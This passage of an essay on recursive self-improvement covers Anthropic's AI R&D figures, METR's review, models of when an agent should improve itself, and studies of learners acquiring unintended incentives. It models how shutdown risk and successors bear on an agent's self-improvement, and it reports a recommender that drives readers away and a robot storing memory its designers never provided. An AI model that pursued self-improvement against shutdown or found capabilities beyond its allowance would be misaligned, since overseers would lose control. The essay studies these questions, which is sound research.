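Rising difficulty on this scale would slow the scenario but not stop it. The number of transistors on a chip rises about three-million-fold if it doubles every two years for 43 years. If twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, an 18-fold increase in research effort over that period implies an *r* of about 0.8 for researchers whose speed never changes. If their speed rose in step with their chips, *r* would increase by 1, to about 1.8.

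Thorstad also raises bottlenecks, which are a greater threat to the scenario. Faster thinking doesn't get a chip factory built any faster, so a 1% gain in thinking speed may speed up progress by much less than 1%. In this calculation, growth would no longer accelerate by itself if that 1% gain sped up progress by less than 0.2%. The disagreement therefore depends heavily on how much research an agent can do by thinking alone.

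Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in tasks such as chess, but this again depends on the units. Each 200-point gain in a chess rating roughly triples the odds of winning, so a steadily rising rating means exponentially rising odds. Neither the rating nor the odds is an established measure of how much better a system would be at research.

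*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) presents a software-based version of Yudkowsky's argument. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they act like a larger workforce, which produces still better systems. This loop doesn't need new chip factories, but the larger workforce may still have to wait for computers to test its ideas.

### Anthropic's measurements of its own research

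Most evidence about this loop comes from AI companies, and the figures in the table are all Anthropic's own. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence from companies as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
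| Code merged per engineer per day | 1 (2024) | 8 times as much (second quarter of 2026) |
| Speed-up of a small model's training code | About 3 times (May 2025) | About 52 times (April 2026) |
| AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. In March 2026, 130 of its research staff answered a poll, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also doubts such surveys in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, because people find it hard to judge how much AI has helped them.

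In the training-code test, Claude must make a working program run faster without failing any checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The comparison with people is useful, but Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much the starting code can be improved.

Code that people have already improved many times leaves much less room for further improvement. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, 82 successive improvements made training 33 times as fast. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models a late version of that code and a budget of up to $10,000 each, and that they made only small contributions. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that people needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1% of speed. Cunningham and Shetty's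 *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps pick apples, because so far they have mostly made the easy improvements, the low-hanging fruit.

The figure for research that Claude "leads" comes from a six-level scale. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at the "leads" level can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of Anthropic's AI research is at this level or the one below, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None is at the highest level, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without human involvement.

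These shares don't measure how much faster the research goes. By Amdahl's law, if the 26% took no time and nothing else changed, the research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with much of the rest, so the true effect could be larger.

Anthropic also has some evidence about research judgement. It took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the work turned out, rated the suggestion of Anthropic's best model above the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

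### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold estimate in a rough calculation. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Let *x* be the proportional gain in research productivity from one more point on the index. Acceleration sustains itself if

1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so *x* has to be above about 0.15.

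The 1 is the return to research, set at that value because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been tripling each year. The 6.5 is the number of points the index rises when efficiency multiplies by about 2.7. Each point would therefore have to make researchers at least 15% more productive.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when any benefit from AI was still uncertain. If researchers became four times as productive over those 16 points, which is probably an overestimate, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. That is still below the threshold, which would require them to have become about nine times as productive.

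The result is sensitive to how fast algorithmic efficiency is assumed to rise. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that it rises tenfold each year, instead of threefold. With the same growth in inputs, the return to research would then be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, which is less than 9%. But if researchers had become only twice as productive, each point would have added just 4%. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

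### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic has set itself a more practical threshold, reached when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In an August 2026 risk report, it said it didn't believe its models had reached that threshold. It then gave METR 11 weeks of access to check the claim, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

METR reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. On a simple reading, the pace would have risen by about a fifth without AI. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, notes that the finding covers only well-specified tasks. It also reports that Anthropic had told investors a few days earlier that it "may imminently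 meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration.

Other people can't fully check METR's estimate, because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Some sceptics attribute the progress to Anthropic's rapidly growing spending on computers. METR considered and rejected this explanation, but readers have to rely largely on its judgement. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) adds that Anthropic commissioned the study and was about to sell shares to the public.

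Even an exact doubling wouldn't prove that the loop sustains itself. 80,000 Hours says Anthropic's test scores follow a line that became about twice as steep around October 2025. A steeper straight line means faster progress at a new constant rate, which a single jump in the usefulness of coding agents might produce. If the acceleration were self-sustaining, the line would keep getting steeper, even without extra staff or computers.

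Anthropic's figures also measure the work of a whole company, where people choose the problems, buy the computers and decide which changes to keep. Agents look less capable when tested alone. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks in AI research, each with a working starting point and a best possible score. GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest of 13 models, closed an average of 29.7% of the gap between the starting score and the best possible score across all the tasks. On pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training a model, no system averaged more than 6.2%. Some of that gap may be impossible to close, because the best possible score can be an error of zero and no model can predict every word of ordinary text.

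## When should an agent improve itself and when should it act?

The lorry planner loads nothing while it practises. Even if it knows how much each day of practice will help, it still has to choose a day to stop practising and start loading. The stopping rules for thinking about a single load are not enough to choose that day, because practice helps with every remaining load.

### An agent with a hundred days

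Suppose an agent has *T* days in all. It spends the first *s* of them improving and produces nothing. It then works at a rate of 1 + *as* units a day, where *a* is the amount that each day of improvement adds to the rate. Its total output is

(T − s)(1 + as).

One more day of improvement adds *a* to the output of every remaining day, but it uses up a day of work at the current rate. The agent should stop when the gain equals the loss, so that a(T − s) = 1 + as. This gives

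s = T/2 − 1/(2a).

With *a* = 0.05, an agent with 100 days should spend the first 40 improving itself. It then works for 60 days at three times its original rate and produces 180 units, compared with 100 if it had started work immediately.

| Days available | Days spent improving | Output | Output without improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 5 | 31.3 | 30 |
| 50 | 15 | 61.3 | 50 |
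| 100 | 40 | 180 | 100 |
| 200 | 90 | 605 | 200 |

An agent with 20 days or fewer should start work immediately. A day of improvement would add at most 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit, which the agent could produce by working that day instead. Beyond 20 days, the more time the agent has, the larger the share of its days it should spend improving, though always less than half.

The agent doesn't have to get *s* exactly right. If it has 100 days and improves for 30 or 50 of them, it still produces 175 units. A big mistake matters much more. After 80 days of improvement, the agent would work five times as fast but have only 20 days left, so it would produce 100 units, the same as if it had never improved.

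### An endless future

Now suppose there is no last day, but the agent values later output less, which economists call discounting. Let *r* stand for the daily discount rate, so that output *t* days from now counts for e^(−rt) of its full value. With *r* = 0.01, a unit produced tomorrow is worth about 1% less than a unit produced today. The agent's total is

(1 + as) e^(−rs) / r,

which is greatest at

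s = 1/r − 1/a,

or at zero if *r* is at least *a*. With *a* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.01, the agent should improve for 80 days, which raises the total from 100 to about 225. If *r* is 0.02, it should improve for only 30 days, and if *r* is 0.05 or more, it should start work immediately.

At a discount rate of 1%, an endless future of work at the original rate is worth 100 units, the same amount an agent with 100 days could produce without improving. Yet the agent with the endless future improves for twice as long, because its remaining time never shrinks, whereas each day the other agent spends improving leaves it one day fewer to use the improvement.

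The agent can reach the same answer with a simpler rule, which is to keep improving as long as another day of improvement raises its rate of work by a larger percentage than the discount rate. On the first day, improvement adds 0.05 to a rate of 1, an increase of 5%. After 80 days, it adds 0.05 to a rate of 5, an increase of 1%, so the agent stops.

### When delay always looks better

The agent stops in that example because its percentage gains keep shrinking. Suppose instead that its improvements compound, so that its rate of work grows by a constant proportion *g* each day. After *s* days the rate is e^(gs), and the total becomes

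e^((g − r)s) / r.

If *g* is less than *r*, the agent should start work at once. If *g* is greater than *r*, the total grows without limit as *s* increases, so starting later is always better. With *g* = 0.02 and *r* = 0.01, every 100 days of delay multiplies the total by about 2.7. An agent that makes this comparison every morning will keep delaying and never produce anything.

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a similar case. God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell, and the man accepts. As he leaves Hell the next evening, God offers him two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell, and he accepts again. God repeats the offer every evening and the man always accepts, so he stays in Hell forever. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes the general pattern as a sequence of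 choices that converges on a choice worth much less than the value the sequence seemed to be approaching. Likewise, the agent gains more the later it starts acting, but gains nothing if it never starts.

Arntzenius and colleagues argue that a perfectly rational agent may need to be able to bind itself. They reject the idea that each of the man's decisions is rational but the whole sequence breaks some further rule of rationality. People face decisions one at a time, so such a rule would give them no reason to choose differently. If the self-improving agent could irrevocably commit to starting on day 500, it would do far better than if it decided afresh each morning. It still couldn't pick a best day, because day 501 would be slightly better. The procrastination paradox is a related puzzle about agents that trust their successors to act.

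The agent postpones work forever only because of these assumptions: its future has no end, its growth never slows, *g* is greater than *r*, it values each additional unit of output equally, and it can't work and improve on the same day.

Suppose the agent could divide its time and spent half of each day improving. With *g* = 0.02, its ability would grow by 1% a day, which cancels the discount. Each day's output would then be worth half a unit today, however far ahead that day was, so the total would be infinite. The agent couldn't use that total to choose between this plan and other plans with infinite totals, but it would be working from the first day.

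A deadline also ends the postponement. An agent that spends the first s of its T days improving produces (T − s)e^(gs), so it does best to work for the last 1/g days. With g = 0.02, that is the last 50 days, however long it has. An agent with 100 days improves for 50 and produces about 136 units. An agent with 1,000 days improves for 950, so an agent with a distant deadline will eventually act, but it may wait a long time first.

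Limits on growth can have the same effect. Koopmans's *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses* (1975) describes an economy that can consume its output or add it to its capital, such as machines and buildings. Each further unit of capital adds less output, and eventually more capital reduces output because so much wears out. At a positive discount rate, the best plan brings capital towards the level at which one more unit returns the discount rate. If the discount rate is 4% a year, the economy should keep adding capital while the next unit returns 6%, and level off as the return falls to 4%. The same rule made the agent stop after 80 days.

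If an agent doesn't discount the future at all, falling percentage gains from self-improvement aren't enough to make it stop improving and act. In the formula s = 1/r − 1/a, the time spent improving, *s*, grows without limit as the discount rate, *r*, approaches zero. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans found that a model with stricter limits on production still had a best path at a discount rate of zero, but not below zero.

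In his classic 1928 paper, Frank Ramsey refused on ethical grounds to give later generations' welfare less weight. Koopmans thought people should find out what an objective would make them do before adopting it. An objective that would make an agent put off work forever fails that test, whatever the ethical case for it.

### Ben-Porath's model of a working life

People face the same choice when they decide how long to study. Ben-Porath (1967), in *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings*, modelled a person who divides time between earning money and building up human capital, meaning the skills that make someone's work more valuable. The person retires at a known date *T*. At time *t*, one more unit of skill is worth

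P = w / (r + δ) × (1 − e^(−(r + δ)(T − t))).

Here *w* is what the unit earns in a year, *r* is the interest rate and δ is the rate at which skill deteriorates. If *w* is $1,000 and *r* + δ is 5%, the unit is worth about $17,300 with 40 years left to work, $12,600 with 20 years left, $4,400 with five years left and nothing on the day of retirement. The person therefore invests less and less as retirement approaches.

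Interest and deterioration enter the formula only as a sum, so a skill that loses 4% of its value each year is as good an investment as a lasting skill would be if the interest rate were four points higher. The lorry planner should invest less in learning about crates if its customers often change their packaging.

In the small model, the agent switches from improving to working all at once. Ben-Porath found the same switch when skill can be produced at a constant cost up to the limit of a person's time. The person studies full-time until a fixed period before retirement, then works full-time. If the agent with *g* = 0.02 and *r* = 0.01 had a deadline, it would switch to working about 69 days before the end. Without the discount, it would switch later, 50 days before the end.

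Ben-Porath notes that real careers don't look like this, and in his main model skill costs more to produce the faster someone tries to acquire it. The person may begin with full-time study, then work and study at the same time, gradually studying less. Without a retirement date, investment in skill during this second phase would stay constant. If skill made the person much better at learning, investment could rise for a while before falling as retirement approached.

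According to the model, people who expect to live and work longer will invest more in skill. *Longevity and Lifetime Labor Input* (Hazan, 2007) adds leisure to the model and derives a condition on lifetime work that must hold for this to happen. American men born between 1840 and 1970 didn't meet it, so longer lives can't have led them to invest more through Ben-Porath's mechanism. For an agent too, *T* has to be the time it will spend using an improvement, which may be much less than the time it will exist.

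### Waiting for a faster computer

An agent can also gain by waiting if other people are improving its tools. In 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked out when a researcher should put off buying a computer. They assumed that the speed available at a given price doubles every 18 months, a version of the trend known as Moore's law. If a job would take *N* months on today's computer and the researcher waits *s* months before buying one, the job ends after

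s + N × 2^(−s/18) months.

A wait of one month takes about 2.3 months off the running time of a 60-month job, so it is clearly worthwhile. It takes only about three weeks off a 20-month job, so that researcher should start now. The dividing line is 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. For longer jobs, the best wait is

s = 26 × ln(N/26).

For a 60-month job, the best wait is about 22 months. A computer bought then is 2.3 times as fast and finishes the job in another 26 months, near month 48. That is a year earlier than if the researcher had started at once.

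Every job worth delaying takes 26 months once it starts, because 1/*g* is 26 months at this rate of progress, as in the compounding model with a deadline. Gottbrath and colleagues call it reassuring that only jobs above a minimum size are worth delaying, because otherwise it would always be worth waiting and nobody would get anything done.

Waiting, unlike practice, leaves the researcher free to do other things, and Gottbrath and colleagues suggest taking time off. But it also makes the researcher depend on other people's progress. *Simulations* (2012) repeats the calculation and warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. If computers stopped improving just as the researcher began a 22-month wait, the 60-month job would end in month 82 instead of month 48. The researcher could limit the delay by checking the trend regularly and starting as soon as progress stalled.

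*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) applies this reasoning to companies that train AI models. A company with a fixed deadline wants better chips but also needs time to use them. If the computing power that a dollar buys grows at a rate of 0.281 a year, the company should start training about 3.6 years (1/0.281) before the deadline. Including improvements in training methods shortens the best run to 1.2 years, and including growing budgets as well shortens it to 6.5 months. The last figure assumes that the company can't add new chips during a run. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the calculation, later put the limit from hardware and software progress at 8.6 months, with a range from 6.1 to 14.2.

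Developers don't seem to make this calculation. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* found that 95 training runs used chips that were on average about two and a half years old. The longest run lasted six months, which fits most of the proposed limits, but this is weak evidence for the model because runs could stay short for many other reasons. Chips improve in jumps every year or two, which makes the improvements hard to plan around, and a company can keep using its chips after a run ends. In a reply, Epoch suggested that developers mainly weigh a better model against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing it late. An agent with competitors may therefore have to act well before it would if it considered only its own progress.

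### Reasons to decline an improvement

Even an agent with plenty of time may have good reasons not to become more intelligent or better informed. Bostrom observes that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for intelligence of its own. Suppose an adviser could immediately triple the output of the agent with 100 days, from one unit a day to three, for a fee of one unit a day. The agent would keep two units a day, or 200 in total, compared with 180 from improving itself. It should hire the adviser instead of training, unless doing both would gain it more.

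Improvement may also take too much effort or be of no use. An agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability can lose money to a bookmaker who offers it several bets that each look good to the agent but together guarantee a loss. Bostrom points out that an agent that never bets, or doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, has little reason to work on making its beliefs consistent.

Sometimes an agent is better off not knowing something. It may want ignorance for its own sake, like a reader who doesn't want to hear how a novel ends. Ignorance can also be strategic, because other people respond to what the agent knows. If thieves know that the agent has no idea which crates hold jewellery, they have no reason to threaten it for the answer. Learning the answer could therefore harm the agent, even if the information took no effort to get.

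An agent may even benefit from giving up abilities it already has. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain, which it no longer needs as much. Similarly, if the lorry planner's firm switched from mixed crates to identical ones, the planner should replace its learned rules with the fixed rule, which uses fewer resources.

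### Limited goals and uncertain survival

Bostrom expects cognitive enhancement to be extremely valuable to an agent with fairly unlimited goals that could become the first superintelligence and use its lead to shape the future. An agent with a limited goal has less to gain. Suppose the agent with *a* = 0.05 needs only *B* units and wants to finish as soon as possible. It finishes after

s + B / (1 + as) days,

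which is shortest when 1 + as = √(aB). If it needs 80 units, it should improve for 20 days and then work for 40, finishing on day 60 instead of day 80. If it needs 20 units or fewer, it shouldn't improve at all. A limited goal also ends the postponement under compounding, as long as the agent wants to finish early, because at some point further improvement takes longer than the time it saves.

An agent that cares only about reaching its target within 100 days can meet a target of 80 units without improving. To reach 150, it has to improve, but it can spend anywhere from 16 to 64 days doing so. It can't produce more than 180 units, so if the target is above 180, it has no reason to prefer one plan over another.

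The agent may also not survive to use what it has learned. Suppose someone might shut it down at any time, and the risk is always *h* per day. The chance that it is still running after *t* days is e^(−ht), so the risk has the same effect as discounting, and the formula becomes

s = 1/(r + h) − 1/a.

With *r* and *h* both at 0.01, the agent should improve for 30 days instead of the 80 it would choose if it were sure to survive. The relevant risk is that nothing will be left to use the improvement, so losing the original machine matters much less if a copy or other successor would carry on with the same skills.

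A higher risk of shutdown always reduces the time an agent should spend improving, but uncertainty about the end date can increase it. An agent that doesn't discount and faces a 1% daily risk of shutdown will run for 100 days on average. It should improve for 80 days, while an agent certain to have exactly 100 days should improve for only 40. The agent at risk should improve for longer because, if it reaches day 80, it can still expect another 100 days on average. It has a 55% chance of being shut down before it produces anything, but its expected output is about 225 units, compared with 180 for the agent with a fixed end date.

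Compounding makes this gamble more extreme. If ability grows by 2% a day and the risk is 1% a day, expected output keeps rising the longer the agent waits. By day 500, expected output is about 148 times what it would be if the agent started immediately, but the agent has less than a 1% chance of still being there to begin.

A limited goal makes such gambles much less attractive. Suppose the agent with *a* = 0.05 and a 1% daily risk wants only to complete 50 units, and gains nothing from partial completion or extra units. If it starts work immediately, it has a 61% chance of finishing before someone shuts it down. Improving for about 12 days first raises that chance to 65%, the highest it can reach. If it improved for 80 days, as an agent that wants as much output as possible would, its chance of finishing would fall to about 41%.

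## Would an agent discover these routes?

The agent with a hundred days could work out when to stop improving because it already knew that improvement was possible and how much each day would add. Omohundro assumes similar knowledge when he claims that systems will seek improvements. For an agent to discover a route for itself, four conditions must hold. The agent must be able to represent itself as something that can be changed, and the improving action must be available to it. Its planning or training must cover a long enough period to include the benefit. Finally, the agent must either try the action or infer its effects.

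The lorry planner could fail any of these. Suppose keeping notes on breakages would save it time on every later load. If its model of the world contains crates and lorries but not the planner itself, it can't compare its decisions with and without notes. If it can't write to any file, it can't keep notes even if it understands their benefit. If it considers only today's load, it will count the time it takes to write the notes but not the time they save later. And even a planner that has a notebook and a year of work ahead may not use the notebook, because it has never tried taking notes or thought about what they could do.

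### Why AIXI wouldn't pay for a faster computer

AIXI is an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far and gives shorter programs more weight. It uses these programs to predict the observations and rewards that would follow each possible course of action, then chooses the best one. No real machine can do this, because it requires unlimited computation.

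AIXI predicts a world that receives its actions and returns observations and rewards, but its own reasoning is not part of that world. Suppose AIXI loads lorries and could buy a faster computer for $600. A given loading order breaks the same crates whichever computer is used to choose it, and AIXI assumes that it will find the best order anyway. Unless it can resell the computer or use it for some other job, buying it makes AIXI's best plan worth $600 less.

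That answer is right for AIXI, which has no use for extra computation, but wrong for a real program that approximates AIXI on a slow machine and often chooses a mediocre loading order. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) explains why such a program can't correct the mistake by looking further ahead. The program evaluates the future with its present model, so its calculation can't account for the model becoming more accurate after an upgrade. It also can't work out in time what it would decide with a faster computer, because it would need that computer to do so.

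### Hibbard's self-modelling agents

Hibbard proposes that an agent should learn the value of upgrades from its own history. At time *t*, the agent looks back at each earlier action and calculates how well things went from then on. Leaving out the parts of Hibbard's formula that concern human values, the value of the action at time *i* is

v(i) = (uᵢ + γuᵢ₊₁ + … + γᵗ⁻ⁱuₜ) / (1 − γᵗ⁻ⁱ⁺¹).

Here *u* is the utility at each step, and γ again sets how much later steps count. The division compensates for the record ending at *t*, so the agent can compare recent actions with older ones. The agent then finds the most probable model that predicts these values from its actions, and takes the next action with the highest predicted value. The effects of better thinking are already in the record, so the agent doesn't need to simulate its future thinking.

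Suppose γ is 0.9 and the lorry planner earns 1 a day. It earns nothing on the day it installs a faster computer, and 2 a day from then on. In a long record, an ordinary day well before the installation has a value of about 10, while the day of the installation has a value of about 18. The planner can learn from this that installing a faster computer is worthwhile, even without knowing why.

But the day before the installation has a value of about 17.2, because the higher earnings followed that day too. With only one upgrade in its record, the planner could easily credit those earnings to whatever it did the day before. It needs several upgrades at different times to tell the upgrade's effect from that of the earlier action.

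The agent also needs to have made those upgrades before. Hibbard therefore suggests a training stage in which designers force various self-improvements on the agent so that it learns their effects, after which it may choose for itself. An agent may sometimes be able to predict the effects of an upgrade it hasn't tried. Hibbard cites a 2013 study by Ferreira, which found that a chess program's rating depends on its search depth regularly enough to predict how well an improved version would play.

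Hibbard's equations require far too much computation to solve exactly, and he suggests deep learning as one way to approximate them. The equations show how an agent could come to value more computing power, but the agent doesn't discover this entirely on its own, because its designers force the first upgrades.

### A memory that nobody provided

Hibbard notes that an agent can choose to improve itself only if its set of actions includes a way to do it. Designers may misjudge what that set includes. In the discussion of Krueger's *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (2019), a commenter quotes an OpenAI blog post about simulated robots. The program controlling one of the robots had no internal memory, but OpenAI believed it sometimes stored information in the position of the robot's arms.

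This could work because the program observes the robot's body at every step. If it raises an arm now, it can respond to the raised arm a moment later. A lorry planner without a notebook could similarly tie a red strap wherever glass had broken. OpenAI offered this use of the arms only as a likely explanation, but it is plausible, so an agent whose memory is taken away may still be able to store information in its body or surroundings.

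### What short episodes leave out

Many learning agents never reason about improving themselves. They acquire their habits in training, and which habits they acquire depends on how far into the future an action's consequences are counted.

In reinforcement learning, a training program makes actions more likely if high rewards follow them. It usually divides experience into episodes, such as single games, and credits an action only with rewards from the same episode. Suppose each of the planner's loads is one episode. Taking notes during the first load lowers that load's score by 1 and raises the score of each of the next nine loads by 3, for a total gain of 9 × 3 − 1 = 26. But the training program credits note-taking only with the loss of 1 in the first episode, so it makes note-taking less likely. It may still teach the planner to read any notes it finds, since reading them raises the score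 in the same episode.

Designers can fix this by rewarding several episodes together. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained an agent in trials, each made up of several episodes in the same small world. Each new trial used a new world. The agent was a recurrent neural network, whose internal state worked as a short-term memory. That state carried over between episodes but reset with each trial. Training adjusted the network to raise its total reward over the whole trial.

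This makes exploration worthwhile. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an agent rewarded over a series of episodes needs to explore quickly to do better in the later ones. Suppose one lever always pays 0.6, while another is equally likely to pay 1 every time or nothing every time. For a single pull, the known lever is better, because the unknown one pays only 0.5 on average. With two pulls, an agent that tries the unknown lever first and then uses the better one can expect 1.3 in total, compared with 1.2 from the known lever alone. With ten pulls, it can expect 7.7 instead of 6.

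Duan and colleagues tested RL² on harder problems of this kind. With five levers and ten pulls, it earned 6.7 on average, as much as the best human-designed method, while random choices earned 5.0. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, it earned 438.9, but the best human-designed method earned 463.7. When they trained the same kind of network to copy that method, it performed as well as the method did. So the network could carry out the better strategy, but reinforcement learning hadn't found it.

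They also trained an agent to find a target in small mazes, with two episodes in each maze. In new mazes, its successful routes averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. In 91.7% of the mazes, the second route was no longer than the first. When the agent got up to five episodes, its routes stopped getting shorter after the second, the last one its training had included. These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly between runs. Even the agent from that run sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again.

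The maze gives weaker evidence of investment than the levers do. The agent has to look for the target in the first episode anyway, so it gives up nothing to learn where the target is. An agent pulling levers may have to accept a lower reward now to find a better lever.

### Learners that invest in their own future data

Designers can also lengthen a learner's horizon by accident. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners whose outputs affect the data they later receive. For example, a program that predicts which news articles people will click can become more accurate by making better predictions or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict.

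Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is present if a behaviour would improve the learner's performance. They call it revealed if the learner would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden otherwise. A learner may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive, perhaps because the behaviour is too hard to learn. To distinguish this failure from a hidden incentive, they built "unit tests" so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

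In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero. Predicting zero for both is best for the current step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be zero at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, always predicting zero gives an expected total squared error of 2 per step. Always predicting just over 0.5 for one number adds 0.25 to its error but removes the other number's error of 1, for a total of about 1.25. A learner passes if it ignores this opportunity and predicts zero for both.

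In the other test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous choice. The table shows its reward in each round.

| Previous choice | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward in the current round, but cooperating adds 1 to the reward in the next round. Cooperating therefore gives up some reward now for more later, like spending an hour on a better loading method. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to count only the current reward, so it should always defect. It fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

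Learners without an extra layer of training almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a form of meta-learning that trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate. The task and the measure of performance stayed the same, but the learners now often failed. Failures were more common when populations were large and copying was frequent.

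Copying can favour investment because a learner that has been cooperating usually gets a higher reward than one that has been defecting, so the outer loop, which does the copying, spreads the cooperator's parameters. Each agent in this test was a single number that set its chance of defecting, so it couldn't represent itself or the future. Selection among many learners can therefore find an improvement without any agent having a model of itself, which an agent needs only if it is going to find the improvement by reasoning.

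Krueger and colleagues suspected two causes and ran a control experiment for each. In one, they used a different outer loop that added up rewards over several steps. Agents learned to cooperate only when that loop covered more than one step, which confirms that a longer horizon can be enough to produce cooperation.

The other experiment had no outer loop. It used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of each action's reward, and again counted only the current round. The agent still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of the five runs, so counting only the current round doesn't guarantee that a learner will ignore the future. Because the agent usually repeats its last choice, it mostly experiences cooperation after cooperation, with a reward of 0, and defection after defection, with a reward of −0.5. It can therefore mistake the benefit of having cooperated earlier for a benefit of cooperating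 now.

Krueger and colleagues also tried to remove the incentive by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that its investment benefited another learner. This reduced cooperation nearly to the level of ordinary learners, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with a small population and very frequent copying.

The method didn't work in a more complicated simulation of news recommendation. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it changed readers' interests and drove some types of reader away sooner. It caused more change than ordinary training only once accuracy passed 60%. The simulation assumed that recommendations affect readers, so it doesn't show how much real recommenders affect them.

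### Do capable systems become self-improvers by themselves?

In his 2019 post, Krueger considered whether something similar might happen to AI systems in general. According to the "convergent rationality thesis", AI systems tend to become more rational and more like agents as they become more capable, even if nobody designs them to. Krueger's example is a goal-directed learner that can consider only a narrow range of hypotheses about the world. If the thesis is right, the learner would tend to widen that range given enough computation and experience, perhaps by taking resources from its surroundings and eventually by modifying itself.

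The strongest argument for the thesis, as the AI researcher Rohin Shah summarised it, is that the simplest program that does a complex enough task well may be one that pursues goals, so training may produce such a program without anyone intending it. Shah expected capable systems to be goal-directed, but mainly because people want to achieve things and goal-directed systems are the kind they know how to build. He doubted that much of the thesis remained without that reason, and suspected that what did remain was false. Krueger agreed that people's deliberate choices were the larger source of risk, and said that the thesis wasn't yet precise enough to simply accept or reject.

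A LessWrong commenter on *Let's talk about convergent rationality* compares a system's possible goals and preferences to places on a flat plain. In this picture, a system may drift as it learns or rewrites itself, but nothing pulls it towards goal-directedness.

Another commenter replies with the example of an agent that is perfectly rational except that its programming makes it certain that 51 is prime (it is 3 × 17). If the agent builds a successor, it has no reason to build this belief into it, because it thinks any intelligent system could confirm that 51 is prime. The successor will therefore not have the error. The commenter concedes that this agent was almost fully rational to begin with, and that agents further from the theoretical ideal, such as humans, might not change in the same way. The example also doesn't explain what would make an agent start building a successor, since this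 agent is already building one.

The unit tests support a narrower version of the thesis, because a change in the training method produced investment that nobody asked for. Agents consisting of one number learned to invest, so great capability wasn't necessary. In the news simulation, though, only the more accurate learners exploited the opportunity, so capability may matter more when the opportunity is harder to find.

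Abram Demski, another commenter, thinks it should take much less evidence to treat the thesis as a concern than to dismiss it. He suggests that even a 1% chance of it being true would have most of the same practical implications. His argument is a reason for caution in designing systems, but it isn't evidence for the thesis.

### Language models already know the routes

An agent that learns only by trial and error may never find an improvement that takes several steps. Suppose a better loading method requires five particular choices in a row, with ten options each time, and gives no benefit until all five are made. A planner choosing at random would succeed on average once in 100,000 attempts, which would take 400 years at 250 loads a year.

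A language model can learn about such improvements from its training text instead of finding them by chance, because that text describes note-taking, practice, faster computers and most other ways to improve. But a model that can explain the benefits of taking notes when asked may still do each task without taking any. The self-editing hyperagents described earlier added a lasting memory to their code, but they were following instructions to modify that code, so they don't show what a model would do unprompted.

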